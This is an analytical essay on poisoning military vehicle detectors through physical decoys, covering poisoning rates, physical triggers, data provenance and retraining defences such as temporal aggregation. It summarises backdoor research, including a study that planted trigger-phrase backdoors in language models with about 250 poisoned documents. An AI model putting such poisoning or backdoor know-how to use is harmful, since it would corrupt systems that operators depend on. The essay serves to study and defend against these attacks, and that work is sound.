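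A strike on a decoy can create a wrong label that operators are especially likely to trust. Suppose drones hit 30 real tanks and 20 inflatables, and the crews log all 50 as confirmed tanks. A second drone films the remains of ten inflatables, and analysts recognise the fabric in eight cases and correct those labels. The other 12 inflatables are still logged as confirmed tanks, so 29% of the remaining 42 tank labels are false.

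Labels are harder to control in the field, because the attacker gets some wrong ones but cannot choose them freely. The sunglasses tests by Dao and colleagues showed that correct labels are a serious obstacle for the attacker. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that works on detectors even with correct labels, but Dunnett and colleagues describe the method as inserting fake objects into image files.

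### How many images one decoy produces

Grosse and colleagues compared their survey with earlier reviews of the research. Of 16 poisoning studies, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the others altered more. Of 32 backdoor studies, 20 altered a share in the same range. The TNO team's most successful attack on its military detectors needed 40%.

Whether decoys can reach such shares depends on how the operator turns video into training images. Suppose the opponent in the invented border region puts out 20 inflatable tanks and never moves them. In one month, drones pass each decoy 15 times, and each pass produces ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The drones also film 100 real tanks, but because these move and hide, each is filmed on only two passes, in different places. Annotators label both the decoys and the real tanks "tank".

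| What the operator keeps | Decoy images | Real-tank images | Decoys' share of "tank" images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| One frame per pass | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| One frame per object and place | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| One frame per pass, if the detector is unsure about it | 240 | 40 | 86% |

The last row assumes that the detector is unsure about 80% of the decoy images and 20% of the real ones.

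Only a sixth of the tank-like objects are decoys, but they appear in 60% of the frames because they stand still in the open. A strict duplicate filter removes this advantage, since all 15 passes over a decoy show the same object in the same field. The opponent could move each decoy four times in the month, which would produce 100 different scenes and give decoys a 33% share, but its crews would have to make 80 moves. If the operator favours unusual images, the decoys' share rises without extra work by the opponent.

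The poisoning rate also depends on the total used to calculate it. If the 500 images in the second row are part of a training set of 50,000, decoys make up 0.6% of the whole set but 60% of its tank images. Dao and colleagues measured the rate within one class, while Liezenga and colleagues at TNO measured it across the whole dataset, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Image counts can overstate the attacker's influence, because 300 frames of one inflatable mostly contain information about that inflatable in that field. The detector may memorise the scene and make no new mistakes elsewhere. Ma and colleagues built their poisoned data from 552 images. A drone would capture more than that in two passes over a single decoy, but the images would vary much less.

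Developers may also multiply the poison by accident, because many generate extra training examples from existing ones. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026), using three-dimensional shapes like those recorded by lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The attacker altered up to 40% of the shapes but kept their labels correct and knew nothing about the victim's model. The poison spread to the generated shapes and affected the decisions of classifiers trained on them. The attacker edited files rather than using physical decoys, so the study supports only the idea that generated data can spread existing poison.

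### Could a fixed number of examples be enough?

These percentages would matter less if an attacker needed a fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found something close to this for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

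Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

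This result may not carry over to images. If it did, an operator could not dilute the effect of decoys by collecting more data, and a single drone pass might seem to supply enough frames. But the 250 documents all differed from one another and contained the same trigger, whereas frames of a decoy show almost the same scene each time, with a trigger that changes with distance, angle and light. The attacker also wrote the gibberish that followed the trigger, which is like choosing an image's label. Finally, almost nothing in ordinary text contradicts a rule about a rare phrase, but a detector's other images of tanks may contradict what it learns from a decoy.

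Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They suspect that a model learns a backdoor only after a certain number of training steps that include poison. This might help someone who poisons images, because the TNO detectors trained on their images 30 times, while a language model usually trains on most documents about once.

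Experiments on detectors give little support for the idea that the same small number of poisoned images is enough to compromise any system. Ma and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, but did not get a satisfactory effect until they also controlled the training. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 100%, two of four detectors often still reported the correct class alongside the false one. However, raising the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned images, so such experiments can't show which of the two matters.

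In the field, it is harder to poison what a model learns about common objects, for which the operator has many varied examples. It may be easier with a rare object. If the operator has 30 images of a new missile launcher, adding ten images of decoys would make decoys a quarter of the class.

### Distance, weather and a change of sensor

A patch that works in digital tests may fail on a real object, which can be distant, wet, half hidden or in shadow. The RAND team tested this with a Jeep and a drone. They used complete knowledge of three detectors to design patterned patches that reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. When the team printed the patches and attached them to the Jeep, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding something at much greater distances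 might take patches the size of football fields.

That was a test of evasion, but poisoning can fail in a similar way. Doan and colleagues studied traffic signs and vehicles filmed from cars and drones. They concluded that the usual method of poisoning with digital images does not produce effective attacks on real-world detectors, although it works on classifiers. Pasted-in sunglasses worked in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, but that may be a poor guide to whether markings would work on tanks seen from the air. Sunglasses cover much of the face in a portrait, whereas a marking on a distant vehicle may cover a few pixels.

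Dunnett and colleagues measured the loss for traffic signs. One attack changed only the training data and was meant to make the detector miss signs marked with a blue square. The table gives the share of marked signs that the detector failed to recognise.

| Detector | Blue square added to the image | Real blue square on a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% |
| DINO | 28% | 27% |
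| YOLOv5 | 65% | 38% |

Other triggers hold up better. *Detector Collapse*, a 2024 study of attacks on self-driving cars, filmed triggers at distances of 1 to 5 metres and from many angles. It found that fixed patterns became much less effective as the view changed, but a real basketball stayed effective. The blue T-shirt also worked in most of the 19 test videos, and distance and lighting affected the results most. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was the way objects interact in space. It worked nearly every time in ordinary conditions and about 5% less often at extreme angles and longer distances.

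*DETOUR* (2026) recommends using visible, meaningful objects as physical triggers, because changes in light, printing or partial obstruction can make semi-transparent patterns fade. The choice of material matters for lidar. *MOBA* (2025) describes a trigger that worked from the left and right in more than 90% of trials, but its success rate fell to 30% at medium distance without the part of its design that compensated for distance.

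Much of the loss in attack success arises when a detector learns a digital trigger and is then tested on a physical one. A physical attacker has an advantage over most of these experimenters because pictures of a decoy already contain real blur, shadow and weather, so the detector learns from the kind of image it will see later. The problem returns if the operator changes the camera or the season changes. Stripes that are obvious in daylight may be invisible to a thermal camera, and a detector trained on inflatables in summer fields may not make the same mistake in snow.

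Field conditions make the attack much harder when it relies on fine patterns, but only somewhat harder when it relies on whole objects or large markings. They may even help the second kind of attack if the same sensors remain in use.

### Knowing the model and its schedule

Evasion attacks can work well even when the attacker knows little about the model. The RAND researchers trained a small image classifier that was 73% accurate, then attacked it. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18%. Both attackers could edit every pixel, however.

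Not knowing the model hinders an attacker more when the poisoning relies on exact calculations than when it uses physical decoys. In the tests on industrial sensors and face templates, poison designed for one model usually failed against another. An inflatable tank gives the attacker less precision but needs no such calculation, because its maker only has to imitate a tank well enough to get the label "tank".

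An attacker may still learn something about the model. Almost half of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed fine-tune models from other organisations, so an outsider may be able to guess which model the operator started with. An army that captures a drone may find the current model on it, but it still won't know which recordings the operator has kept or how the next version will differ.

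The retraining schedule is harder to discover. If an operator retrains every one to six months, an attacker must keep the decoys out for six months to be sure of covering at least one round of training. An attacker who tries to exploit the poisoning too early will face the old detector, and waiting too long gives the operator time to collect better examples. An attacker who can leave the decoys out for years doesn't need to know the date of each update, but still has to guess when the effect is strong enough to use. Lack of inside knowledge makes the attack harder, more because the attacker has to guess the timing than because they don't know the model's design.

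### Seeing whether it worked

Researchers can test a poisoned model immediately, change the poison and try again. Liezenga and colleagues noted that choosing the patch size and poisoning rate would take trial and error that a real opponent presumably could not carry out unnoticed. In the industrial survey, 39.5% of practitioners said outsiders could send inputs to their model, and 48.1% said outsiders could not. An opponent is unlikely to be able to test a military detector this way.

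An army could try to check whether its poisoning worked by watching how often its opponent attacks its tanks. Suppose drones attack 40% of exposed tanks, and poisoning would reduce this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the army would have to observe about 360 exposed tanks before the update and another 360 afterwards. Even then, changes in weather, ammunition or people could have caused the drop, rather than the detector.

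An attacker who tests a trigger also gives the system's operator a chance to learn from it. In a simulation by the RAND team, placing small radar reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

Researchers can also score an attack as successful in the laboratory when it would be useless in the field. Many count a misclassification whenever the detector reports the false class, even if it also reports the true one. When Dunnett and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on real signs, one poisoning attack produced the false class for 94% of them, but the detector still reported the true class for 99%. An analyst who saw the same object marked as both "truck" and "tank" would probably look again.

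The lack of feedback makes physical poisoning much harder to improve. This lack matters less to an army that would have put out the decoys anyway to draw fire, because any effect on the next detector requires no extra resources.

### What favours the attacker outside the laboratory

A search for pasted patches or altered pixels will find nothing in a genuine photograph of an inflatable tank.

An army can also prepare a deception for years in peacetime, while its opponent is collecting images and has few strikes or captured vehicles to check them against. Most experiments last one or a few training runs. A long preparation is more likely to reveal the deception, for example if someone photographs the same "tank" from the ground. It helps only if the opponent keeps old images or continues to record the decoys.

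The shortage of military images may be the attacker's greatest advantage. Liezenga and colleagues had no suitable public dataset, so they had to assemble a small one. None of the three models in RAND's drone test had a class for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building. Zhang and colleagues describe a lack of public radar images that show vehicles in larger scenes. Armies have private collections, but these may also contain few examples of an opponent's newest or best-hidden equipment. A few convincing decoys could then make up much of the data a detector learns from about that equipment.

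### The assumptions compared

| Laboratory assumption | Effect of the field on the attack | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sets the labels | Harder | A person, model or strike report has to supply the wrong label |
| The poison reaches the needed rate | Harder for common objects, possibly easier for rare ones | A decoy produces many images but little variety |
| The poison survives real conditions | Much harder for fine patterns, less so for whole objects | Cameras lose detail, but real recordings already include blur and weather |
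| The attacker knows the model and schedule | Harder | Decoys need little knowledge of the model, but their timing is uncertain |
| The attacker can see the result | Much harder | Other causes hide the effect of retraining |

### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would trace the effect of physical decoys on a retrained detector without giving the attacker access to any files. It could use delivery vans and cheap imitations of them on a closed site, with a detector that nobody relies on. One team would place the imitations without access to the model, the labels or the training schedule. Another would film the site for several months, then select and label footage and retrain the detector as it normally does. Its annotators would know that there might be imitations in the footage, but not where.

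The researchers would run three training processes on the same footage. The first would use the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. The second would use correct labels for every imitation, to show whether wrong labels caused the damage. The third would replace every scene containing an imitation with an ordinary scene. Each process would select its own images in every round, because a model's mistakes affect what it collects next. The researchers would repeat each process several times to measure the normal variation between training runs.

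Researchers would test every version of the detector on real vans in other places and seasons and with other cameras, recording missed vans, false alarms and objects that received two classes. They would also vary the number of imitations separately from the amount of clean data, such as by combining 10, 40 or 160 imitations with 5,000 or 50,000 clean images. Collecting more clean images would offer little protection if 40 imitations did the same damage at both sizes, but it would work if the damage almost disappeared with 50,000.

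The researchers should also count how many scenes with imitations remain after selection, labelling and the removal of duplicates. If annotators recognised nearly all the imitations, an undamaged detector would show only that these imitations were poor, not that a detector could resist better ones.

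## What a record of origin can prove

An operator who suspects that decoys have damaged a detector has to trace the detector's errors back to particular recordings. This requires provenance, a record of where, when and how each piece of data originated and of every later change to it. Good provenance can show that nobody has altered a photograph of a tank, but it can't show that the tank was real.

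### From the camera to the model

Suppose that on 3 March a mast camera in the invented border region photographs something shaped like a tank. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes *Content Credentials*, the technical specification of an open standard for recording the origin of such a picture. Under this specification, the camera first calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It combines the hash with statements about the picture, called assertions, such as which camera took it. It then signs this package with a secret key and embeds it in the image file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the package and whether the picture has changed since.

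A signature can be trusted only as far as its signing key is protected. C2PA (2025) explains that a trust list names the organisations that may issue signing certificates, and that each certificate records how secure the signing product is. In war, an opponent who recovered a drone and extracted its key could sign fake pictures in the operator's name until the operator revoked the certificate.

A camera's clock can be wrong, so an outside service has to confirm the time. A time-stamp authority receives the picture's hash and returns it with a signed time, which proves that the picture existed by then, though it may be older. C2PA lets a drone that was out of contact obtain its stamp later, provided its certificate has not expired. An operator could also set an earliest time by sending the drone a fresh random number before take-off and having the camera sign that number with every picture.

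The place where a picture was taken is harder to establish. C2PA records it as an assertion, and the signer vouches for assertions it created but not for those it gathered. If someone feeds a drone's satellite receiver a false position, the camera may sign that position along with the picture. The operator knows where its mast cameras stand, but it would have to check a drone's position against the flight log or landmarks in the image.

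Later steps add to the chain. When somebody crops the picture, the new file can list the original as its "parent", and an annotator can add the label as another signed statement. If somebody crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard, the chain has a gap, and the next signer implicitly takes responsibility for the crop.

Finally, the operator links the detector to its training data. One way is to calculate a single hash for the whole of March's training set:

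$$h_{\text{March}}=H(h_1,y_1,\,h_2,y_2,\,\dots,\,h_n,y_n)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of image $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The operator stores the list and its hash with the new detector, and changing any image or label would produce a different hash. If a patrol discovers in June that the tank was made of fabric, the operator can look up every version trained on the picture and return to an earlier one if necessary.

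### What security agencies recommend

The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only database of the data and its changes. The operator signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the revision. A resized or flipped copy that the operator keeps gets its own entry. Before each training run, the operator checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator stops the run and audits the whole database.

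The agencies also ask for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. C2PA plans to support one such method, ML-DSA, once common software libraries support it reliably. Until then, an operator who wants to follow both documents would have to add a second signature of its own.

These measures work well against tampering. Some image datasets are lists of web links, and an attacker can buy an expired web address from the list and replace the pictures there. The agencies estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough control to poison such a dataset, and that in one case $60 could be enough. If the dataset's makers stored a hash of each original picture, the replacements will not match. Hashes don't help against an inflatable tank, because the original picture already shows the decoy.

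In March 2026, agencies in eight countries followed with a broader guide, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It is more explicit about this limit. Hashes and signatures show only that data matches what its source released, so they do not reveal earlier changes. The guide also recommends keeping data from external sources on isolated systems until the operator has tested it. A mast camera belongs to the operator, so its footage might skip this quarantine even though the opponent decides what stands in front of the lens. Quarantining all images of places the operator does not control would make more sense.

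One part of the 2025 advice from NSA and its partners could mislead an operator who faces staged behaviour. It suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may hold for an intruder who acts quickly, but an opponent who repeats behaviour just inside a detector's limits produces the gradual change that the agencies associate with drift.

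### An authentic picture of a fake tank

The picture from 3 March passes every check. The signature belongs to the mast camera, the hash matches, and the time and place are correct. Nobody has edited the file, and the annotator who typed "tank" signed the label honestly. C2PA warns that provenance alone does not establish whether a picture is true or accurate.

Camera makers face a related problem when somebody displays a fabricated picture on a screen and photographs it with a signing camera. A depth sensor might detect that the screen is flat, but that check would not catch an inflatable tank, which has depth, casts a shadow and was physically present at the recorded place and time.

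Provenance could even help an append-only attacker if the operator gave signed pictures more weight in training or exempted them from other checks.

### Finding the images that do the damage

Provenance does let the operator sort training images by sensor, place and period, then measure what each group does to the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They compared a model trained with a group of data to one trained without it, and discarded the group if the model did better without it. In symbols, the harm from group $g$ is

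$$\Delta_g=E(D)-E(D\setminus g)$$

where $E(D)$ is the number of test errors after training on all the data, and $E(D\setminus g)$ is the number after training on everything except $g$. One decoy picture among thousands may have no measurable effect, but all the pictures from one camera might.

Suppose the operator has six months of images from each of 20 mast cameras, and a test set of 400 confirmed real tanks from other places. The current detector misses 60 of the tanks. Retraining it without camera 7's images reduces the misses to 32, while leaving out any other camera's images results in between 56 and 63. The operator then retrains the detector six more times, each time leaving out a different month of camera 7's images. The two steps take 26 extra training runs in total, compared with 120 to test each month from each camera separately.

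The method works best when the opponent has concentrated its decoys. If the decoys are spread evenly across ten cameras, leaving out one camera removes only a tenth of them, and the errors may hardly change. Leaving out a larger group, such as a whole district or season, could reveal the effect. NCSC-NZ describes a similar approach of training several models on different subsets and investigating any subset whose models give markedly different results. The guide adds that this may cost too much where the risk is low.

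Both methods would miss a backdoor unless the test images contained the trigger. A high $\Delta_g$ also does not prove an attack, since a dirty lens or a careless annotator could have the same effect. Camera 7 might also be the only one with pictures of tanks in snow. When $\Delta_g$ is high, the operator should therefore inspect the group and delete only the images that turn out to be wrong.

### Confirming what stood in the field

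To learn whether the tank was real, the operator needs evidence beyond its appearance in one photograph, most obviously from another kind of sensor. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues imagined a search for a valuable vehicle that combined camera images, intercepted radio signals and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night. A printed patch that confuses the camera would not work on the other two, so the researchers concluded that combining sensors reduces the risk from attempts to hide things.

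That conclusion does not automatically apply to decoys. The researchers left deception for future work and noted that decoys are possible against all three kinds of sensor. A multispectral decoy imitates the real object to several kinds of sensor at once, for example with a painted shell for cameras, a heater for thermal imaging and metal reflectors for radar.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the opponent has 100 real tanks and 100 inflatables. A camera-based program accepts 90% of both as tanks. A thermal program accepts 80% of the real tanks but only 5% of the inflatables, and a radar program accepts 80% and 10%. Heaters and reflectors raise both of the inflatables' lower figures to 70%. If the programs make their errors independently, the operator's rule for accepting the label "tank" has these results:

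| Rule for accepting "tank" | Real tanks accepted | Plain inflatables accepted | Heated inflatables with reflectors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera accepts | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| At least two sensors accept | 93 | 13 | 87 |
| All three accept | 58 | Fewer than 1 | 44 |

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the share of "tank" labels that are false from 50% to 12% when the decoys are plain inflatables, but the share remains at 48% with the better decoys. Requiring all three sensors to agree lowers it only to 43% and rejects 42 real tanks, many of them perhaps parked with cold engines. A detector trained on the accepted images might then learn not to label cold tanks as tanks.

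Some of these additions are cheap. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a metal corner reflector one foot wide can appear on radar like an object of 500 square metres. But it shows up as a bright spot, so a radar with enough resolution to show a vehicle's outline could still expose the decoy. The opponent must also build, power and maintain a more complicated decoy for each extra sensor.

How the operator combines the sensors also matters. Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting, citing a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. They recommend keeping a continuous history of each object and matching new observations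 to it whatever the current classification.

Such a history is useful for training data too. If a drone returns in April and May to photograph the object seen on 3 March, the operator can treat all the pictures as evidence about one object. A tank that never moves, leaves no tracks and sags in the cold deserves a closer look. A broken-down tank may not move either, so staying still proves little by itself. The opponent can move its decoys and make vehicle tracks around them, but it has to keep up the deception for weeks instead of for one photograph.

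A person on the ground, or a low-flying drone with a good camera, can often tell whether an object is a decoy. There are too few people to inspect everything, and in the RAND scenario they review only the objects that the software reports. If the detector had learned to ignore real tanks, the reviewers would never see the ones it missed. The operator should therefore also give them a random sample of images in which the detector found nothing. If 1% of those images contain a missed tank, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

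### Recording how each label was reached

Several confirmations may all rest on the same appearance. The full history of the label from 3 March might look like this:

- **3 March:** The detector proposes "tank" with 88% confidence.
- **5 March:** An annotator sees the proposal and the photograph, and accepts the label.
- **9 March:** A drone crew uses the same detector to find the object, attacks it and reports a destroyed tank.
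- **2 June:** A patrol photographs torn fabric at the site, and an analyst changes the label to "decoy".

The label's three apparent confirmations by 9 March, from the detector, the annotator and the crew, all relied on how the object looked from above, so one good imitation could have produced all three. The patrol's photograph is the first independent evidence.

Signed revisions, which the agencies recommend, preserve the names and the order of events. The operator would also need to record what evidence each person used and whether they had already seen the model's answer, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these details a year later. Hershkovitz likewise recommends that government agencies require provenance controls while datasets and models are still in development, instead of waiting until deployment.

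With those details on file, the operator can use the patrol's discovery to correct the labels on more than one picture. They can search for every "tank" label from the same district that is based only on overhead images, and have people check those objects before the next round of training.

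## Safeguards on retraining

An operator who retrains every month may install the next detector before anyone has checked suspect labels in the field. Safeguards on retraining limit the damage that unchecked data can do in the meantime. Most of them slow the update or discard some of the data, so they also make the detector slower to adapt to real changes.

### Holding new data back

The simplest safeguard is to store new images for a fixed period before training on them. In the inflatable example, a mast camera photographed the decoy on 3 March and a patrol found its torn fabric on 2 June. A three-month wait would have let the operator correct the label one day before training, but with a one-month wait the image would have entered training in April, labelled "tank". Waiting does not correct labels by itself, so if no patrol had visited the site, the image would have entered training in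 June with the same wrong label.

Attackers have already targeted systems that learn continuously. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two cases in which attackers relied on a system's continuous updates. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to change Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program so that VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, would misclassify that family of ransomware.

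When the change is real, delaying retraining means the detector misses more trucks. Suppose 20 newly striped trucks pass the cameras each day, and the old detector misses 30% of them while a retrained one would miss 10%. Each month of delay then adds about 120 missed trucks. The operator can reduce this number by retraining without delay on images backed by independent evidence, such as photographs of a captured truck.

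### Limiting each source

A cap limits the share of the training data any one source may supply. In the simple anomaly detector, an attacker with 10% of the data could move the centre by only 0.11 radii. A cap could hold an attacker to that share, but only if the operator knows which data come from the same source.

If each of 20 cameras is capped at 5% of the images, an opponent who puts decoys in front of eight of them could still supply up to 40%. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out a similar problem with user data, where one attacker can pose as many users. Capping the number of images per object works better. In the earlier example, keeping one frame of each object in each place cut the decoys' share of "tank" images from 60% to 9%, although no cap helps on a road that only one army uses.

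Caps also discard honest data. A new kind of truck may appear in one district first, and the camera there would reach its limit when its pictures were most useful.

### Screening data with a trusted test

Nelson and colleagues, who poisoned the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also proposed an early defence called RONI. According to NIST, it examines each example separately and rejects any that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training data.

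Checking ten thousand images this way could take ten thousand training runs. Testing whole batches takes fewer runs but can miss a slow attack. Suppose the number of tanks a detector misses varies by about five between training runs on identical data. A batch that adds two missed tanks would pass, and twelve such batches could add 24 in a year. The operator should therefore compare each candidate model with a version from a year ago as well as with the current one.

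A trusted test can also lead the operator to reject good data. If every truck in the test is green, learning about striped trucks may slightly lower the score, and the operator would discard the pictures it most needs. Adding striped trucks to the test solves this, but somebody should have captured or inspected those trucks. Otherwise the opponent can influence the test as well as the training data.

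At this stage the operator can also run checks such as the patch detector, the task-to-task check and the directional detector for face templates. NIST warns that screening works better against attacks that control a large share of the data than against stealthy ones. It also cites a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

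### What a fixed test set misses

After training, the operator tests each candidate model on the same set of images so that scores are comparable across versions. NIST says that ordinary performance measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a model's answers in general, but it calls attacks on a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against".

An overall score can hide a large rise in missed tanks, so the operator should set a separate limit on missed tanks. It should also set limits for each season and type of terrain before seeing the results, so that it isn't tempted to loosen them for a model it favours.

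None of these limits can reveal a trigger that is missing from the test pictures. The operator can search the training data for markings that nearly always occur with one label, such as stripes on trucks, and test them on something else. For instance, the operator could photograph a captured tank painted with stripes and see whether the detector still recognises it as a tank. This could expose a false association before the opponent exploits it, and the photographs would help to correct it. But the training data will contain many harmless associations, so the operator has to choose which are worth testing.

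A fixed set also goes out of date, and after two years it may contain few of the vehicles on the road. Replacing the whole set would make it impossible to compare new scores with old ones. The operator can instead keep the old images and report results separately for each year's additions.

### Trying the new version first

A candidate that passes can run beside the old detector for a few weeks without anyone acting on its output. Both versions process the same images, and reviewers examine the cases where they disagree. If the cameras record 50,000 vehicles in that time and the versions disagree about 1% of them, reviewers have 500 cases to check. The operator then installs the new version on a few masts before extending it to the rest.

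A staged release like this tests the detector in current conditions, which a fixed test set cannot do. It will still miss a backdoor if the opponent hides the trigger until the release is complete.

The delays from these safeguards add up. Suppose the army repaints its trucks with stripes at the start of May. If the operator stores May's images until the end of August and spends September on training and trials, the first detector that has learned the stripes enters service in October. Without the safeguards, it could have entered service in June.

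### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. It is quick if the operator has kept the old weights, but it undoes everything correct the detector has learned since. If poison entered in March and somebody discovers it in September, the February version will not have been trained on any striped trucks. The operator must also recheck the images that the poisoned versions selected or labelled after March, even if those images show nothing staged.

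### A vote among models from different months

Rollback would be easier if each month's data affected only part of the system. Some earlier defences split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. This can protect an answer against a limited number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi's method, temporal aggregation, splits the data by date instead. Its protection depends on how long an attack lasts, not on how many examples the attacker adds.

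They measure an attack in two ways. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it went on:

$$\tau_{\text{earliness}}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1,\qquad \tau_{\text{duration}}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when collection ends. If collection ends in November and the decoys appear only in images from September and October, the earliness is three months and the duration is two months.

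Each month, the operator trains a new model on data from only the latest $n$ months. The $k$ newest models then vote on every input, and the system gives the answer with the most votes. In a tie, it gives the tied answer that comes first in a fixed list.

An attack that began $\tau$ months ago cannot have affected models whose data all came from before then. At worst, the attacker controls all $\tau$ newer models and makes them vote for the same wrong answer. Let $V(y)$ be the number of votes for answer $y$ among the $k-\tau$ older models. The attack cannot change the answer $y$ if, for every other answer $y'$,

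$$V(y)\ \ge\ V(y')+\tau+b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a tie would go to $y'$ and 0 if it would go to $y$.

Suppose the operator of the border system has 11 monthly models, which vote on whether an object is a tank or a truck. Five of the six oldest vote "tank" and the other votes "truck". The next two vote "tank". The table shows how much protection these votes give.

| Attack began | Votes of the older models, tank to truck | Most votes "truck" could get | Is the answer "tank" secure? |
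|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ago | 7 to 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes |
| 4 months ago | 6 to 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Yes |
| 5 months ago | 5 to 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | No |

In this example, a calculation from the models' votes shows that an attack could have changed the answer only if it began at least five months ago. A five-month attack might still fail, because the attacker would have to control the votes of all five newer models, but its failure is not guaranteed. Because the calculation needs only the votes, the operator can repeat it for every object without knowing whether any data is poisoned.

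The guarantee for duration also covers attacks that ended some time ago. If each model uses $n$ months of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ consecutive models, and the operator doesn't know which ones. Suppose the three newest models in the example also vote "tank", making the total 10 to 1. When each model uses one month of data, a three-month attack leaves at least seven votes for "tank" against at most four for "truck", whenever the attack took place. When each model uses three months, the same attack could affect five models, leaving as few as five votes for "tank" against six for "truck".

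### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. The researchers tested on each month after the first 36, using only models trained on earlier months, which gave 91,329 test headlines.

A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and temporal aggregation with 24 monthly models was almost as accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, aggregation guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Eleven months is close to the maximum for 24 models, because no vote is secure once the attacker might control more than half of them.

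The researchers did not carry out any attacks. They assumed the headlines were clean and calculated from the votes how long an attack would have needed. The guarantee therefore covers attack methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the time limits.

Old data also affected accuracy unevenly in the experiment. The table compares single models trained on the latest month with those trained on the latest 12 months.

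| Category | Latest month | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

Old data did the most harm in world news, while travel and college benefited from having more examples. A vehicle detector could suffer from both outdated data and too few examples, since camouflage can change within weeks and a single month may contain very few pictures of a rare launcher.

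### Dates, patience and the cost of voting

Temporal aggregation assumes that attackers can choose when to act but can't directly set the dates on their examples. This suits an operator's own sensors, because the operator can date each picture by when its system first received it, and an opponent can't put an inflatable into last January's images. For photographs from social media, the operator should use the date it first collected them, whatever date the uploader gives. The method can also help on a road that only one army uses, because it doesn't require a limit on the attacker's share of the examples.

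The guarantee for duration requires strict separation between months. Many continually learning systems lack this separation because they start each round of training from the previous weights, or let the current detector select and label new images. In such a system, decoys that the attacker removed at the end of March could still affect every later model. The guarantee for earliness still holds, because it assumes that the attacker controls every model since March.

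An opponent who stages the same scenes for years defeats both guarantees. With 11 monthly models, six months of successful poisoning can give poisoned models a majority, and after 11 months no clean model remains in the vote. An army can leave decoys in place for much longer in peacetime. The operator could keep 60 monthly models, which might protect some answers against attacks that began up to 29 months ago, but models from five years ago would then help identify today's vehicles.

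The vote also delays learning from real changes, because the older models outvote three months of new data whether it is real or staged. If a new kind of tank appears and all the old models classify it as a truck, a set of 11 monthly models needs six months of pictures before the newer ones form a majority.

One compromise is to let the newest model make some decisions on its own. If the operator mainly fears missing tanks, the newest model could raise extra alerts for people to check, while only the full vote could dismiss an object. For a weapon, it would be safer instead to let the newest model stop a strike but not approve one.

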